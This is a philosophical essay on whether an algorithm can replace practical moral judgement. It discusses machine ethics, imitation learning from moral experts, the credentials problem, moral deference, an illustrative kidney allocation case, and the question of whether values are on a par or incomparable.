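# Moral decisions without an expert to imitate: can practical judgement be replaced by an algorithm?

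## The claim and the preconditions of a good moral decision

Machine ethics studies how to make machines behave ethically. In the twentieth century it was mainly a theme of science fiction, but in 2005 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence devoted a workshop to it. Researchers usually sort its methods by where a machine's moral standards come from. In top-down systems, people write the standards as rules. In bottom-up systems, the machine learns them from examples or from rewards and penalties. Hybrid systems combine the two. *Principles2Plan* (2025), which presents a tool for turning ethical principles into machine plans, still starts from this division.

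If one of these methods fully worked, a machine would have practical judgement, the ability to see what a particular situation requires and to choose well in it. Philosophers since Aristotle, who called it phronesis, have treated this ability as the mark of a mature person. Both a transplant doctor and a parent settling a quarrel need it.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, argue that no algorithm can replace practical judgement. Two of them are computer scientists, and the third works on the philosophy of education. Their argument starts from the way machines learn games.

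### Learning by objective and learning by imitation

A program can learn tic-tac-toe by playing through every possible game and marking each move according to how the game ended. It ends up with the best possible strategy, which guarantees only a draw, even though nobody programmed that strategy. Chess has far too many positions for this, but a program can still record its games and count how often each kind of position led to a win. Génova and colleagues call this learning by objective, and it works because the program can always check whether it has won.

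They expected their simplified version to beat only modest players. Real systems were already much stronger. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. Within 24 hours it played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level.

A program that learns a game by imitation studies the moves of good players and tries to move as they would, regardless of who won. Researchers now call this imitation learning, and they call the people whose choices the system copies its demonstrators. Maia, a set of nine chess models, is a pure case. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) explains that each model learned from players in a different band of skill, so one plays like a weak club player and another like a fairly strong one. *Modeling the Centaur*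 (2024) reports that Maia picks the human's actual move more than half the time, in a game that offers over 30 moves a turn on average. Because it copies people, Maia also shows most of the human biases that the paper looked for, including a bias toward captures and checks.

Imitation also works where nobody can define success. Génova and colleagues' example is a program that grades school essays. Suppose it can measure features of an essay, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, such as spelling, readability and originality. It needs a single grade, so it adds them up with weights:

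score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Because nobody knows the right weights, the program starts with random ones and adjusts them until its scores agree with what most expert teachers say. The teachers can compare essays in pairs instead of giving marks, in which case the program looks for weights that put the preferred essay higher in as many pairs as possible. Either way, nobody has to define literary quality. The same technique yields a moral scoring formula if people are asked which of two courses of action is more ethical. MIT's Moral Machine survey set out to collect roughly this kind of judgement for driverless cars.

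Developers of language models use much the same two methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where a program can automatically check a model's answers and reward correct ones, which are mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games, but not ethics. For open-ended tasks, developers typically train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answers human raters prefer. This is a learned reward function, a rule that gives each answer a number for the system to maximise. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward on small language models. Progress on open-ended tasks required the reward model; with an automatic checker, it levelled off whatever prompts the researchers used. *RLPR* (2025) does without a checker by rewarding a model for making a reference answer more probable, but somebody has to supply that answer.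 On a contested moral question, both the reward model and the reference answer therefore depend on somebody's verdicts, meaning their answers about what to do, apart from their reasons.

### What ethics fails to supply

Génova and colleagues think the goal of ethical behaviour is not well defined, but grant that learning by objective might work in ethics if it were. A child-care robot would first have to decide which beings deserve consideration and predict the consequences of its actions. It would then have to compare the pleasure of a game with the pleasure of a sweet and factor in health and education, using weights that Génova and colleagues call "rather arbitrary".

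Imitation still requires a moral judgement about whom to imitate. If researchers leave sadists out of a survey of moral opinion, they have applied a moral standard before collecting any data. The same problem arises when a system picks up a prejudice from the people it copied. Its makers treat the prejudice as a fault to correct, so they cannot really believe that the majority sets the standard.

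In the chess comparison, a program can imitate grandmasters without knowing what winning is, but only because tournaments have already ranked the players by wins and losses. Without that objective, there would be no ranking and so no agreed list of people worth copying. Imitating experts and pursuing an objective are therefore less independent methods than the paper suggests, and ethics may lack experts to imitate because it lacks an agreed objective.

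However, people can disagree about principles and still agree about cases. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) retells the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's experience on a US national commission that drew up guidelines for research on human subjects. The 11 commissioners could agree on particular cases but not on which principles justified their verdicts. A learning system could copy the shared verdicts without the principles. This was one appointed body working on one subject, and its example does not help where verdicts diverge, but it does show that a learner can have something to copy even when the objective is missing.

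Génova and colleagues are also not sceptics, since they write that people already know "in a way" what is good and bad before any survey starts. If so, people can presumably tell some better demonstrators from some worse ones. The remaining complaint is that they make this judgement outside the machine.

### Two claims, which can come apart

The paper contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that there is no agreed group of people whose moral choices a system should learn from. The second is that no algorithm can supply practical judgement, however its makers build it.

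The history of Go shows why the lack of a model would not settle the matter. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play. The successor had nobody to copy and did not need anybody. (It did have a win condition, which is why the example helps less with ethics than it might.)

Suppose instead that everyone agrees on one wise judge, and a system trains on ten thousand of her decisions. It might still fail on the next case because the feature that matters there never came up before. Or it might match her decisions every time, but for reasons she would find absurd. So even a perfect expert to imitate would not refute the claim about algorithms.

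Génova and colleagues' version of that claim is narrower than it first sounds. They allow that robots can perhaps learn to do the right thing, but they deny that this is all there is to ethics, since an ethical life also involves wanting to be a good person and responding to other people as individuals. Someone who only wants good decisions about parole or transplants could accept all of that and still use a machine to make them.

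### Codifiable and computable

The word "algorithm" can mean a set of stated rules, such as "give the organ to whoever has waited longest", or a trained neural network, which turns a description of a case into a verdict by doing a large amount of arithmetic with numbers set during training. A decision is codifiable if someone could state a finite set of rules for it that a clerk could apply without further judgement. A decision is computable if some program can produce it, even if that program is a network whose workings nobody can state as rules.

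Génova and colleagues think it hardly matters whether people write the code or the machine learns it, because either way the result is mechanical behaviour according to a code of rules. They are right in one sense, since a person with enough time could do a network's calculations by hand. But philosophers who doubt that ethics can be codified have in mind rules about things like need, promises and harm, which a person could understand and follow. They usually trace this doubt to Aristotle's *The Nicomachean Ethics*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he held that many ethical generalisations "hold only for the most part". A network's list of several billion numbers is not a rule of the kind he was discussing, so an argument that defeats such rules may not apply to the network.

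Researchers disagree about how well these networks can be understood. Anthropic, a company that builds large language models, states on its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding network mechanisms and towards nearer-term safety work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. In contrast, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) offers the working hypothesis that researchers can already understand most neurons, even in very large models. Even if that is correct, a catalogue of what each neuron responds to would fall far short of a rule book that could replace the network.

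Rest and colleagues draw on research in cognitive science to argue that people can report the products of their thinking but not the operations that led to them. A good judge may therefore also be unable to state her rules, so that inability cannot be what distinguishes her from the machine.

Génova and colleagues open by asking whether ethics is a computable function. This is a low bar in the strict sense, because a lookup table can compute the function for any finite list of cases with one right verdict each. The hard parts are finding the right table, knowing that it is right, and dealing with cases that have several good answers or none. They also cite a theorem that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will harm humans. The theorem is sound, but it rules out only a method that never fails, and nobody has shown that people have one.

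Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, takes nearly the opposite view of learned systems. Observers attributed the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov to brute-force search and human-designed rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo, by contrast, found moves that professionals then studied and adopted, and Lu concludes that it had "a structured form of practical rationality". A future AI might be to ethics what AlphaGo is to Go, though Lu does not think current language models have reached that point. Professionals took AlphaGo's strange moves seriously because those moves won games. As before, the weakness is that there is no comparable test for a strange moral verdict, so it is unclear how anyone would tell insight from error.

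Developers have started to aim at judgement directly. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its model Claude to behave, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It keeps firm rules for situations where errors would be very serious, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. It also acknowledges that relying on judgement makes behaviour less predictable and less transparent. The document uses the term "practical wisdom", which a commentary in Lawfare identifies as Aristotle's phronesis. Stating this aim is not evidence that the training achieves it.

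### One kidney and two patients

Génova and colleagues mention choosing an organ recipient as a decision that people might give to a learned system. The following case is invented and leaves out most of what a real transplant service would consider. One kidney is available, and two patients could receive it.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 60 |
| Years waited | 1 | 6 |
| Years of life left without the transplant | 12 | 3 |
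| Years of life left with the transplant | 30 | 11 |

A gains 18 years from the kidney and B gains 8. B has waited six times as long and will die much sooner without it. But A will die at 47 without the kidney, and B passed that age long ago.

The result of the essay-grading formula depends heavily on the weights. Suppose each year of life gained counts for *g*, each year of waiting counts for *t*, and nothing else counts. A then scores 18*g* + *t* and B scores 8*g* + 6*t*. A scores higher if *t* is less than 2*g*, that is, if a year of waiting matters less than two years of life, and B scores higher if it matters more. Neither the arithmetic nor the medical facts determine what *t* should be.

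### What a good decision requires

Aristotle thought that good action requires more than a good result. A person can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone else dictated it, without knowing any grammar. To act justly, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a formed and stable character". Of these conditions, he says, the arts require only knowledge, because the worth of a work of art lies in the finished thing. Chess is an art in this sense, because a strong move is strong whoever or whatever plays it.

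He counts an act as just if a just person would do it, even when the person doing it is not just. So a machine, or a bribed official, could make the just choice by giving the kidney to the right patient, without choosing justly.

The psychologist James Rest reached a partly similar list by studying moral behaviour. His 1983 Four Component Model names moral sensitivity, moral judgement, moral motivation and moral character or action. A review of ethics teaching in the health professions, *The emerging trends of healthcare professions’ ethics education in recent 10 years*, presents them as a sequence in which all four must work together, so a doctor who reasons well about a problem she noticed too late has still failed. Narvaez (2017), in *Ethical Skill Assessment*, treats the components as learnable skills, like those of football or chess. Aristotle would probably accept this comparison for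 sensitivity and judgement, where an observer can assess the output, but resist it for motivation.

Put together with the difficulties that Génova and colleagues raise, these sources give five preconditions:

- Noticing what matters. This is Rest's moral sensitivity, the skill of seeing which features of a situation count morally, and it includes seeing whose interests are at stake. The kidney table does this work in advance, since somebody has already decided that age belongs in it and that, say, dependent children do not.
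- Foreseeing results. Rest's model folds this into sensitivity: *A Duty to treat?*, an article on Bangladeshi physicians during COVID-19, defines that component as including "how our actions affect others". Génova and colleagues treat prediction as a difficulty in its own right, and it deserves separate treatment because someone can care about the right things and forecast them badly. All four survival figures in the kidney case are forecasts.
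- Weighing. Rest calls it moral judgement, and for Génova and colleagues it is the problem of valuing consequences. In the example it comes down to *t* and *g*, assuming that a ratio is even the right way to think about it.
- Settled character and motive. This comes from Aristotle, and from Rest's last two components. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* warns against reading such character as mindless routine; it is an active condition, from which a person chooses knowingly. A surgeon who picks A because A's father funds the hospital gives the same verdict as one who picks A for the 18 years, but nobody should trust her with the next case.
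- Answering for the choice. The support here is thinner. *A Duty to treat?* counts "accepting responsibility for the outcome" as part of Rest's moral motivation, and Génova and colleagues object that a learned formula cannot give reasons for a grave decision. Neither Aristotle's three conditions nor Rest's four components list it separately. It belongs on the list because someone has to explain the decision to the patient who did not get the kidney.

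A machine need not meet all five preconditions itself. A hospital, for example, could let software do the forecasting and handle the rest itself. The first three mostly concern whether the decision turns out well, and the last two who made it and how.

People have long disagreed about how much motive should count. Those who judge a decision by its results point out that the results determine whether patients live or die, and that an official's good intentions don't comfort someone who was harmed. Those who judge by intention reply that results continue indefinitely and depend partly on what others do later. Génova and colleagues side mainly with intention. They imagine a killer robot that evades any rule counting only immediate effects by arranging for its victim to die a week after it acts. If the rule covered a month or a year, the robot could delay the death further. They concede that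 intention and results cannot be fully separated, since anyone who acts intends some consequence.

Suppose the hospital gives the kidney to A after careful thought, and A dies within a month from an infection that nobody could have predicted. The outcome was bad, but the decision was sound if judged by its intention. Many people who care about results would also call it sound, because they look at what the hospital could reasonably have expected. If software made the choice, we could inspect its forecasts and its record in the same way. Its intention is harder to assess. Génova and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what a robot's intentions are without first explaining what it is to be a subject who knows and wills.

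## Whether there are moral experts to copy

A hospital that wanted software to learn the kidney decision from people would first have to choose the people. It could choose chess players by looking up tournament results, or radiologists by comparing their readings of scans with what surgeons later found. Someone who can neither play chess nor read a scan can make these checks, because the results do not depend on anyone's opinion of the expert.

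The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks ethics has no check as good as those for weather forecasts or shoemaking. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, she gives the example of a weather app that predicts rain within half an hour, which its owner can check by going outside. Cobblers may hold rival theories of shoemaking, but customers find out whose shoes last. Two well-known moral philosophers, Peter Singer, who judges acts by the suffering and happiness they cause, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Immanuel Kant, hold theories that lead them to different answers. Someone who wants to know which of them is more reliable has to use her own moral judgement, which is what she hoped to improve on.

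### The credentials problem

The philosopher Michael Cholbi describes a "credentials problem": people who need a moral expert cannot tell whether the expert's advice is correct, and those who can tell don't need one. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, points out that every field has a similar imbalance. Physicists, for example, can check one another's claims, while laypeople mostly cannot. But laypeople can at least see whether the rocket flies. Pierson and Gibert add that someone with bad moral judgement will tend to choose advisers who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good navigator.

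Génova and colleagues ask how researchers who want to leave sadists out of a moral system's training data would know which respondents are sadists. Anyone who assembles such data faces this problem, because somebody has to read the answers and judge that some of them are cruel. How much moral judgement this takes depends on whom the researchers want to exclude.

McGrath thinks ethics differs from weather forecasting only in degree, and she suggests some indirect checks on a person's moral judgement. Suppose Ann and Ben have disagreed about ten moral questions over the years, and Ann later came to agree with Ben on eight of them. She then has some reason to expect him to be right about the eleventh. But this record depends on Ann's own later judgement, so it would look the same if Ben were merely persuasive.

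History allows a larger version of this test. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women, and both were utilitarians, who hold that people should bring about as much welfare as possible. McGrath grants that such a record counts in favour of utilitarians today, although a fair test would also have to score the Kantians and the followers of Aristotle. The test scores past thinkers by present-day opinion, so a reformer whose cause never caught on gets no credit, even if he was right.

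She also thinks that unjust societies tend to go badly, so unrest is some evidence of injustice. This provides an outside check, but it is slow, and unrest has many other causes.

### Singer's case for moral experts

*From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015) recounts why most leading moral philosophers in mid-twentieth-century Britain denied that their subject could tell anyone what to do. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad thought that ethical theory could not teach people to act rightly, just as the mathematics of a ball's flight could not teach them golf.

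In *Moral Experts*, Singer (1972) took the opposite view. He argued against Gilbert Ryle, among others, who had claimed that telling right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replied that honesty is easy until it conflicts with something else. Someone who is overpaid by a rich man, and who cares about both honesty and charity, still has to work out whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief.

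Someone has to work out the answer to a moral question, and Singer describes what that involves. To decide whether to eat meat, for example, a person needs facts about animal suffering, farming methods, human health and the food supply. She then has to select the relevant facts, combine them with her moral views, and allow for the possibility that her taste for meat is biasing her judgement. Singer concludes that someone who knows moral arguments well and has plenty of time should reach a sound answer more often than someone with neither advantage.

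Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, supports this conclusion with an argument from how people make serious moral decisions. When deciding how much to give to charity, for example, people often wait while they read, talk to friends and check themselves for self-interest. They expect their later answer to be better than their first reaction, since otherwise the delay would be pointless. Moral philosophers have spent far longer on such questions, know the published arguments and have had colleagues criticise their views. Lohmar argues that if people should trust their prepared future selves over their present selves, they should expect philosophers to be more reliable too.

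Singer later listed the qualifications of a moral expert as logical skill, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the main theories and the relevant facts, and time to think. McGrath objects that this would make an expert of any undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course. Professors who have all of these qualifications to a very high degree still contradict one another.

If philosophers are evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so a hospital that followed one at random would do no better than tossing a coin. Where nearly all philosophers agree, for example that a surgeon should not sell the kidney, nearly everyone else agrees as well. Expertise would therefore be most useful on questions where training moves most people towards a right answer that untrained people tend to miss. There may be many such questions, but neither Singer's argument nor Lohmar's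 shows how many.

Singer's own later method suggests that philosophers are best at finding inconsistencies between moral beliefs, a skill they train for. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but most do not condemn someone who fails to spend a similar sum on saving a child's life abroad. Singer argues that these beliefs are inconsistent, but he accepts that this does not settle which one to give up. People can start condemning the failure to give, or they can decide that the child in the pond need not be rescued. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) gives philosophers a similarly modest role, in which they set out the costs and benefits of moral theories and other people may weigh these differently.

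### How ethicists judge and behave

Cholbi borrows the philosopher Julia Driver's distinction between expertise in reaching correct moral verdicts, in behaving well, and in analysing what morality is. A person may have one of these abilities without the others, just as a grammarian may be a poor poet. Researchers have tested professional philosophers on the first two.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman studied verdicts on cases such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, either by diverting the trolley or by pushing a man into its path. People's verdicts on one version tend to depend on which version they read first. The order has no moral importance, so it should not affect an expert's verdict. But in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise, and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported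 that it affected professional philosophers at least as much as other academics.

This is awkward for the expertise defence. As Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, its supporters accept that irrelevant factors distort ordinary people's moral intuitions, but argue that philosophical training makes professionals more reliable, as training does in mathematics. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. But much of that feedback presumably comes from other philosophers, whereas a chess player gets feedback by losing games. The order effects show that training failed to remove one error that everyone can recognise as an error, though not that philosophers judge worse than other people.

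Some developers have trained systems on ethicists' verdicts. They could reduce the effect of case order on those verdicts with little effort, by presenting the cases in different orders and discarding any verdicts that change. This would not remove mistakes that an ethicist makes consistently.

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the conduct of ethics professors with that of other philosophers and professors in other fields, and found that the ethicists did not behave better overall. For example, Pierson and Gibert mention that ethicists are more likely to believe that people should donate to charity, but do not donate more. McGrath responds that seeing doctors smoke outside a hospital gives nobody a reason to doubt their medical knowledge. That seems right about doctors, but only because there is separate evidence that they know what smoking does. For ethicists, good conduct would have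 been one of the few outward signs of their moral knowledge.

The mismatch between what ethicists say and what they do matters for imitation learning, because a system could copy either. A system that learned about charity from ethicists' stated views would recommend giving more than one that learned from their actual donations, which are ordinary in size. The stated views aren't obviously the better guide. McGrath points out that if nobody could live as a theory demands, some people would take that as a reason to doubt the theory.

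### Machines that people rate as experts

Other researchers have asked the public to judge moral advice directly. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, people who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by humans. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used that model. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) chose a harder comparison, the advice of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, who is a professional philosopher. Raters thought a language model's advice was slightly better. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) say the result shows that a model can rival an expert ethicist in "perceived moral expertise".

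The ratings measure how people perceive the advice. Developers typically train language models to give answers that human raters prefer, so one would expect high ratings whether or not the advice is right. Raters may respond to clear writing, a considerate tone or agreement with their own views. If they could reliably recognise the correct answer to a hard moral question, there would be no credentials problem, and they would have little need of the columnist or the model. The ratings are still useful because they would probably expose advice that most people find plainly bad.

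Zhu and Lazar instead use philosophers' work as the standard. Philosophers had written rubrics for a test called MoReBench, listing what a good analysis of each dilemma should contain. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the free-form answers of three leading models scored between 68% and 72% against these rubrics. When Zhu and Lazar had the models write rubrics themselves, the models' rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content and included many considerations the philosophers had left out. The test required rubrics to be general, but 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke this rule, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

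So some of the models' apparent weakness came from the experts' marking scheme. But the checklist result is less impressive because small models did nearly as well as the leading ones. Their checklists captured 81% to 86% of the philosophers' content, though their free-form answers scored only 53% to 58%. Listing relevant considerations may be easy. Almost any model would list age, waiting time and years of life gained for the kidney case. The difficulty there was how much a year of waiting should count against a year of life, which a list is not enough to decide. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish the knowledge needed to write a rubric from the ability to organise it into a reasonable answer.

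### Taking someone's word for it

Even if the hospital found an expert, it might be wrong to act on her verdicts without seeing the reasons for them. Philosophers call acting this way moral deference. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. McGrath's example is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but gives it up because his wife says it is immoral. Nobody would find it strange if he turned left because she has the better sense of direction. McGrath sets aside cases in which the other person merely has more facts or less of a stake, since relying on her then is plainly sensible.

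Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks that a person who relies on someone else's moral judgement can lack moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills does not condemn all deference, because some people judge so badly that they would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

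Howell worries about character. A person may learn from a trusted friend that she ought to help the needy and still feel no inclination to do it, because the belief isn't connected to the rest of her outlook. Hills replies that a moral belief from a person's own intuition can be just as isolated. Taking someone's word could also be a first step towards a better-connected set of beliefs.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is a general problem with relying on moral testimony. People ask for moral advice all the time. An engaged couple, for example, might ask a friend whether it is fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. Sliwa argues that some examples are disturbing for other reasons. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he had to ask. McGrath also sees no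 objection in principle. If moral questions have correct answers, some people are probably better placed to find them, and the difficulty is identifying those people.

Sliwa seems to be right about everyday advice. Hills's point is stronger in the transplant case, where a hospital that merely deferred to an expert could tell the patient who didn't get the organ what the expert had decided but not why. It also applies to a system trained on verdicts alone, because the verdicts don't include the reasons that would guide an expert in a slightly different case. Robert Sparrow goes further, arguing that a machine would lack the moral authority to advise anyone, however good its verdicts were.

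### The wise person as a measuring rod

Hills's ideal comes partly from Aristotle. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes the passage where he compares the virtuous person to a carpenter's rule because she sees what is true in every situation. This seems to give the hospital a standard without a rule book. The right choice is the one a person with practical judgement would make.

If we define the right choice as the one a person with practical judgement would make, and identify such people by their right choices, the definition is circular and the hospital learns nothing from it. The carpenter's rule suggests a better reading. A carpenter uses a rule to check whether a plank is straight, but the rule doesn't make it straight. In the same way, a wise person may detect which choices are right without her approval making them right, in which case the definition isn't circular.

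The practical difficulty remains, because a carpenter should check a ruler before trusting it, for example by holding it against a taut string. The hospital could similarly test its candidates on cases with clear answers and reject those who get them wrong. It might also look for traits such as fairness and steadiness under pressure, although recognising fairness already takes some moral judgement. Neither method is circular as long as people know some moral truths before they find the expert. But the hospital cannot check in this way whether someone who does well on the clear cases will also do well on the hard ones.

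### Partial experts and clear errors

The best reply to the claim that there are no moral experts is that people seeking advice don't need a complete one. As Hills says, they need someone who is right about the question they face, who is much easier to find than someone who is right about every question. Sliwa compares moral skill to reading X-rays, which improves with practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness, and a student from a minority group may be better at telling a racist joke from a merely tasteless one. Such backgrounds don't guarantee good judgement, but they can make one person more reliable than another about one kind of case. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* similarly argues that if philosophers understand moral problems better, then other things being equal they also judge them better.

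Partial expertise also makes the credentials problem less severe. Hills retells the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to notice it. He can sometimes see that a remark was subtly sexist once a woman explains why. Recognising a good answer can be easier than finding one, as with a crossword clue. So Peter can keep track of who notices sexism that he misses, and use that record to decide whom to trust when he cannot follow an explanation. Persuasive people with bad judgement could still mislead him.

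Clear errors are even easier to identify. Cholbi thinks that nearly everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people, whether or not they act on it. In *Moral Knowledge*, a review of McGrath's book of the same name, Phillips (2020) reports McGrath's view that ordinary people can know slavery is wrong without systematic reflection. Excluding sadists from a training sample takes only this kind of common knowledge. Génova and colleagues are right that the exclusion is a moral judgement, but most people are competent to make it.

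Demonstrators may not need to share a moral theory. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* describes a hospital ethics department whose members hold different theories, and it argues that their competence doesn't depend on which theory is correct. Many of the uncertainties they face are about facts, such as whether a patient is in pain or able to make decisions. Cholbi disagrees, arguing that people seek out a moral expert when their own intuitions conflict, so the expert has to offer reasons that can only come from a theory. Both may be right about different cases, since people don't need a moral theory to settle a question of fact but might need one to resolve a conflict of values.

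However, what counts as a clear error has changed over time. Phillips quotes McGrath's observation that countless people in the past would have found it obviously false that slavery is unjust. If a developer in a slave-owning society had removed only the demonstrators everyone recognised as wicked, the respectable slaveholders would have remained. Today's common knowledge may have similar gaps.

The filter also removes only the worst candidates. In the kidney case it would exclude a surgeon who takes bribes and an official who dislikes one patient's religion. It would leave many conscientious people, some of whom would give the kidney to the 35-year-old and some to the patient who has waited six years.

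## When several choices are equally defensible

The surgeons who would give the kidney to the 35-year-old and those who would give it to the patient who has waited six years may all be making a good choice. If so, finding a better expert would not help, because there is no single right answer for the expert to know. A case can lack a single right answer for several reasons, and a learning system would need something different for each.

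### Why a case may have no single answer

Morality sometimes permits more than one choice. A donor who can afford to support one of two equally effective charities does nothing wrong whichever she picks. A system that learns from donors like her has to learn which options are acceptable. Even if 60% of donors chose the first charity, choosing the second would not be a mistake.

In other cases values conflict and have no common measure. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot all be reduced to one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) recounts that Isaiah Berlin, the view's best-known defender, held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy cannot be ranked on a single scale. W. D. Ross had argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, but offered no formula for deciding which should give way. In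 the kidney case, years of life conflict with fairness to people who have waited. A system that adds the two together assumes an exchange rate between them, and to avoid that assumption it would need some way to keep them separate.

Reasonable people also disagree about moral questions. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares moral disagreement with two easier kinds. If two friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, an AI system can treat their opinions as evidence. If one wants to ski and the other to snorkel, the system can look for a fair compromise. But if they disagree about whether they have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, the system's developers have to decide whether it should treat the friends' opinions as evidence, seek a compromise, or apply a moral theory regardless of what the friends think.

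Disagreement and conflicting values can each occur without the other. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines that all experts in ethics agree, with complete certainty, that no single weighting of fairness against efficiency is correct. The choice would be just as hard even though nobody disagreed. People also once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, even though it was wrong all along.

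Finally, the right act may depend partly on who is choosing. The philosopher Peter Winch discussed Captain Vere in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, who has a young sailor hanged for a killing even though he believes the sailor is innocent before God. Winch wrote that he could not have done this in Vere's place, but he did not conclude that Vere acted wrongly. If Winch is right, a record of Vere's decision shows only what was right for Vere, and a system would also have to know whom it was choosing for. Many philosophers disagree and hold that what is right for one person is right for anyone in the same circumstances. Winch's idea also seems less suited to the kidney case, because a patient's chances shouldn't depend on which surgeon is on duty.

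### Adding six months

Someone could accept that life and fairness are separate values and still call the kidney case a tie. Philosophers test such claims with the small-improvement argument.

Suppose a conscientious official studies the two patients and concludes that neither has the better claim. New test results then show that A would gain 18 and a half years from the kidney instead of 18, which makes A's claim a little stronger. If the two claims had been exactly equal, the extra six months would put A ahead. But the official may find the choice no easier. In that case the claims were not equal to begin with, and since neither was better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse and equal) held between them.

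The scoring formula from the kidney example cannot reproduce this judgement. A's score (18*g* + *t*) and B's (8*g* + 6*t*) are equal only if a year of waiting counts for exactly two years of life (*t* = 2*g*), and then the extra six months put A ahead by half of *g*. No other rule that gives each patient a single number can reproduce it either, because if neither number is higher, the two are equal, and any increase in A's number breaks the tie.

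One might object that six months is much smaller than the error in any survival forecast, so the official may not trust the new figure. Chang (2017) avoids this problem in *Hard Choices* with an example about dessert. A diner tries lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither tastier. If the improvement was too small to notice, she can add more cream and some cinnamon. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so missing information doesn't explain her judgement.

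Nobody has that kind of authority over which patient has the stronger claim. Chang replies that people can be certain enough for practical purposes in some such cases, and that once the dessert example shows the pattern is possible, we should be open to finding it elsewhere. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the official is right about the kidney.

### Parity and its rivals

Ruth Chang's own explanation is that the two options are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She separates the size of a difference from its direction. Sorbet differs greatly in taste from a saucer of mud, and the difference favours the sorbet. There is zero difference between the sorbet and itself. The sorbet and the pie do differ, but the difference favours neither. Chang thinks this sounds odd only because people picture values as weights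 on a scale.

Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think such options are incomparable, meaning that nothing positive can be said about how they rank overall. Chang's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out for artists, can be adapted to the kidney. A patient just like A who would gain only one month clearly has a weaker claim than B, so these two can be compared. The gain can then be increased a month at a time until it reaches A's 18 years. If one extra month can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and B are comparable too. Luke Elson has objected that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing nearly all of them does.

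A third explanation is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. "Has the better claim" may have borderline cases too. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the argument of that name cannot rule this out. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for cases in which all three usual relations plainly fail. Rabinowicz doubts this in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle Broome relies on. The more modest version remains attractive because everyone already accepts that words can be vague, whereas parity requires a new relation.

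Perhaps one patient does have the better claim and nobody knows which. Wang calls this a minority view and rejects it, using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even perfect forecasts of what he would achieve and how she would suffer would not make the choice easy. But the student might still not know how much each outcome matters, and better forecasts would not tell him that.

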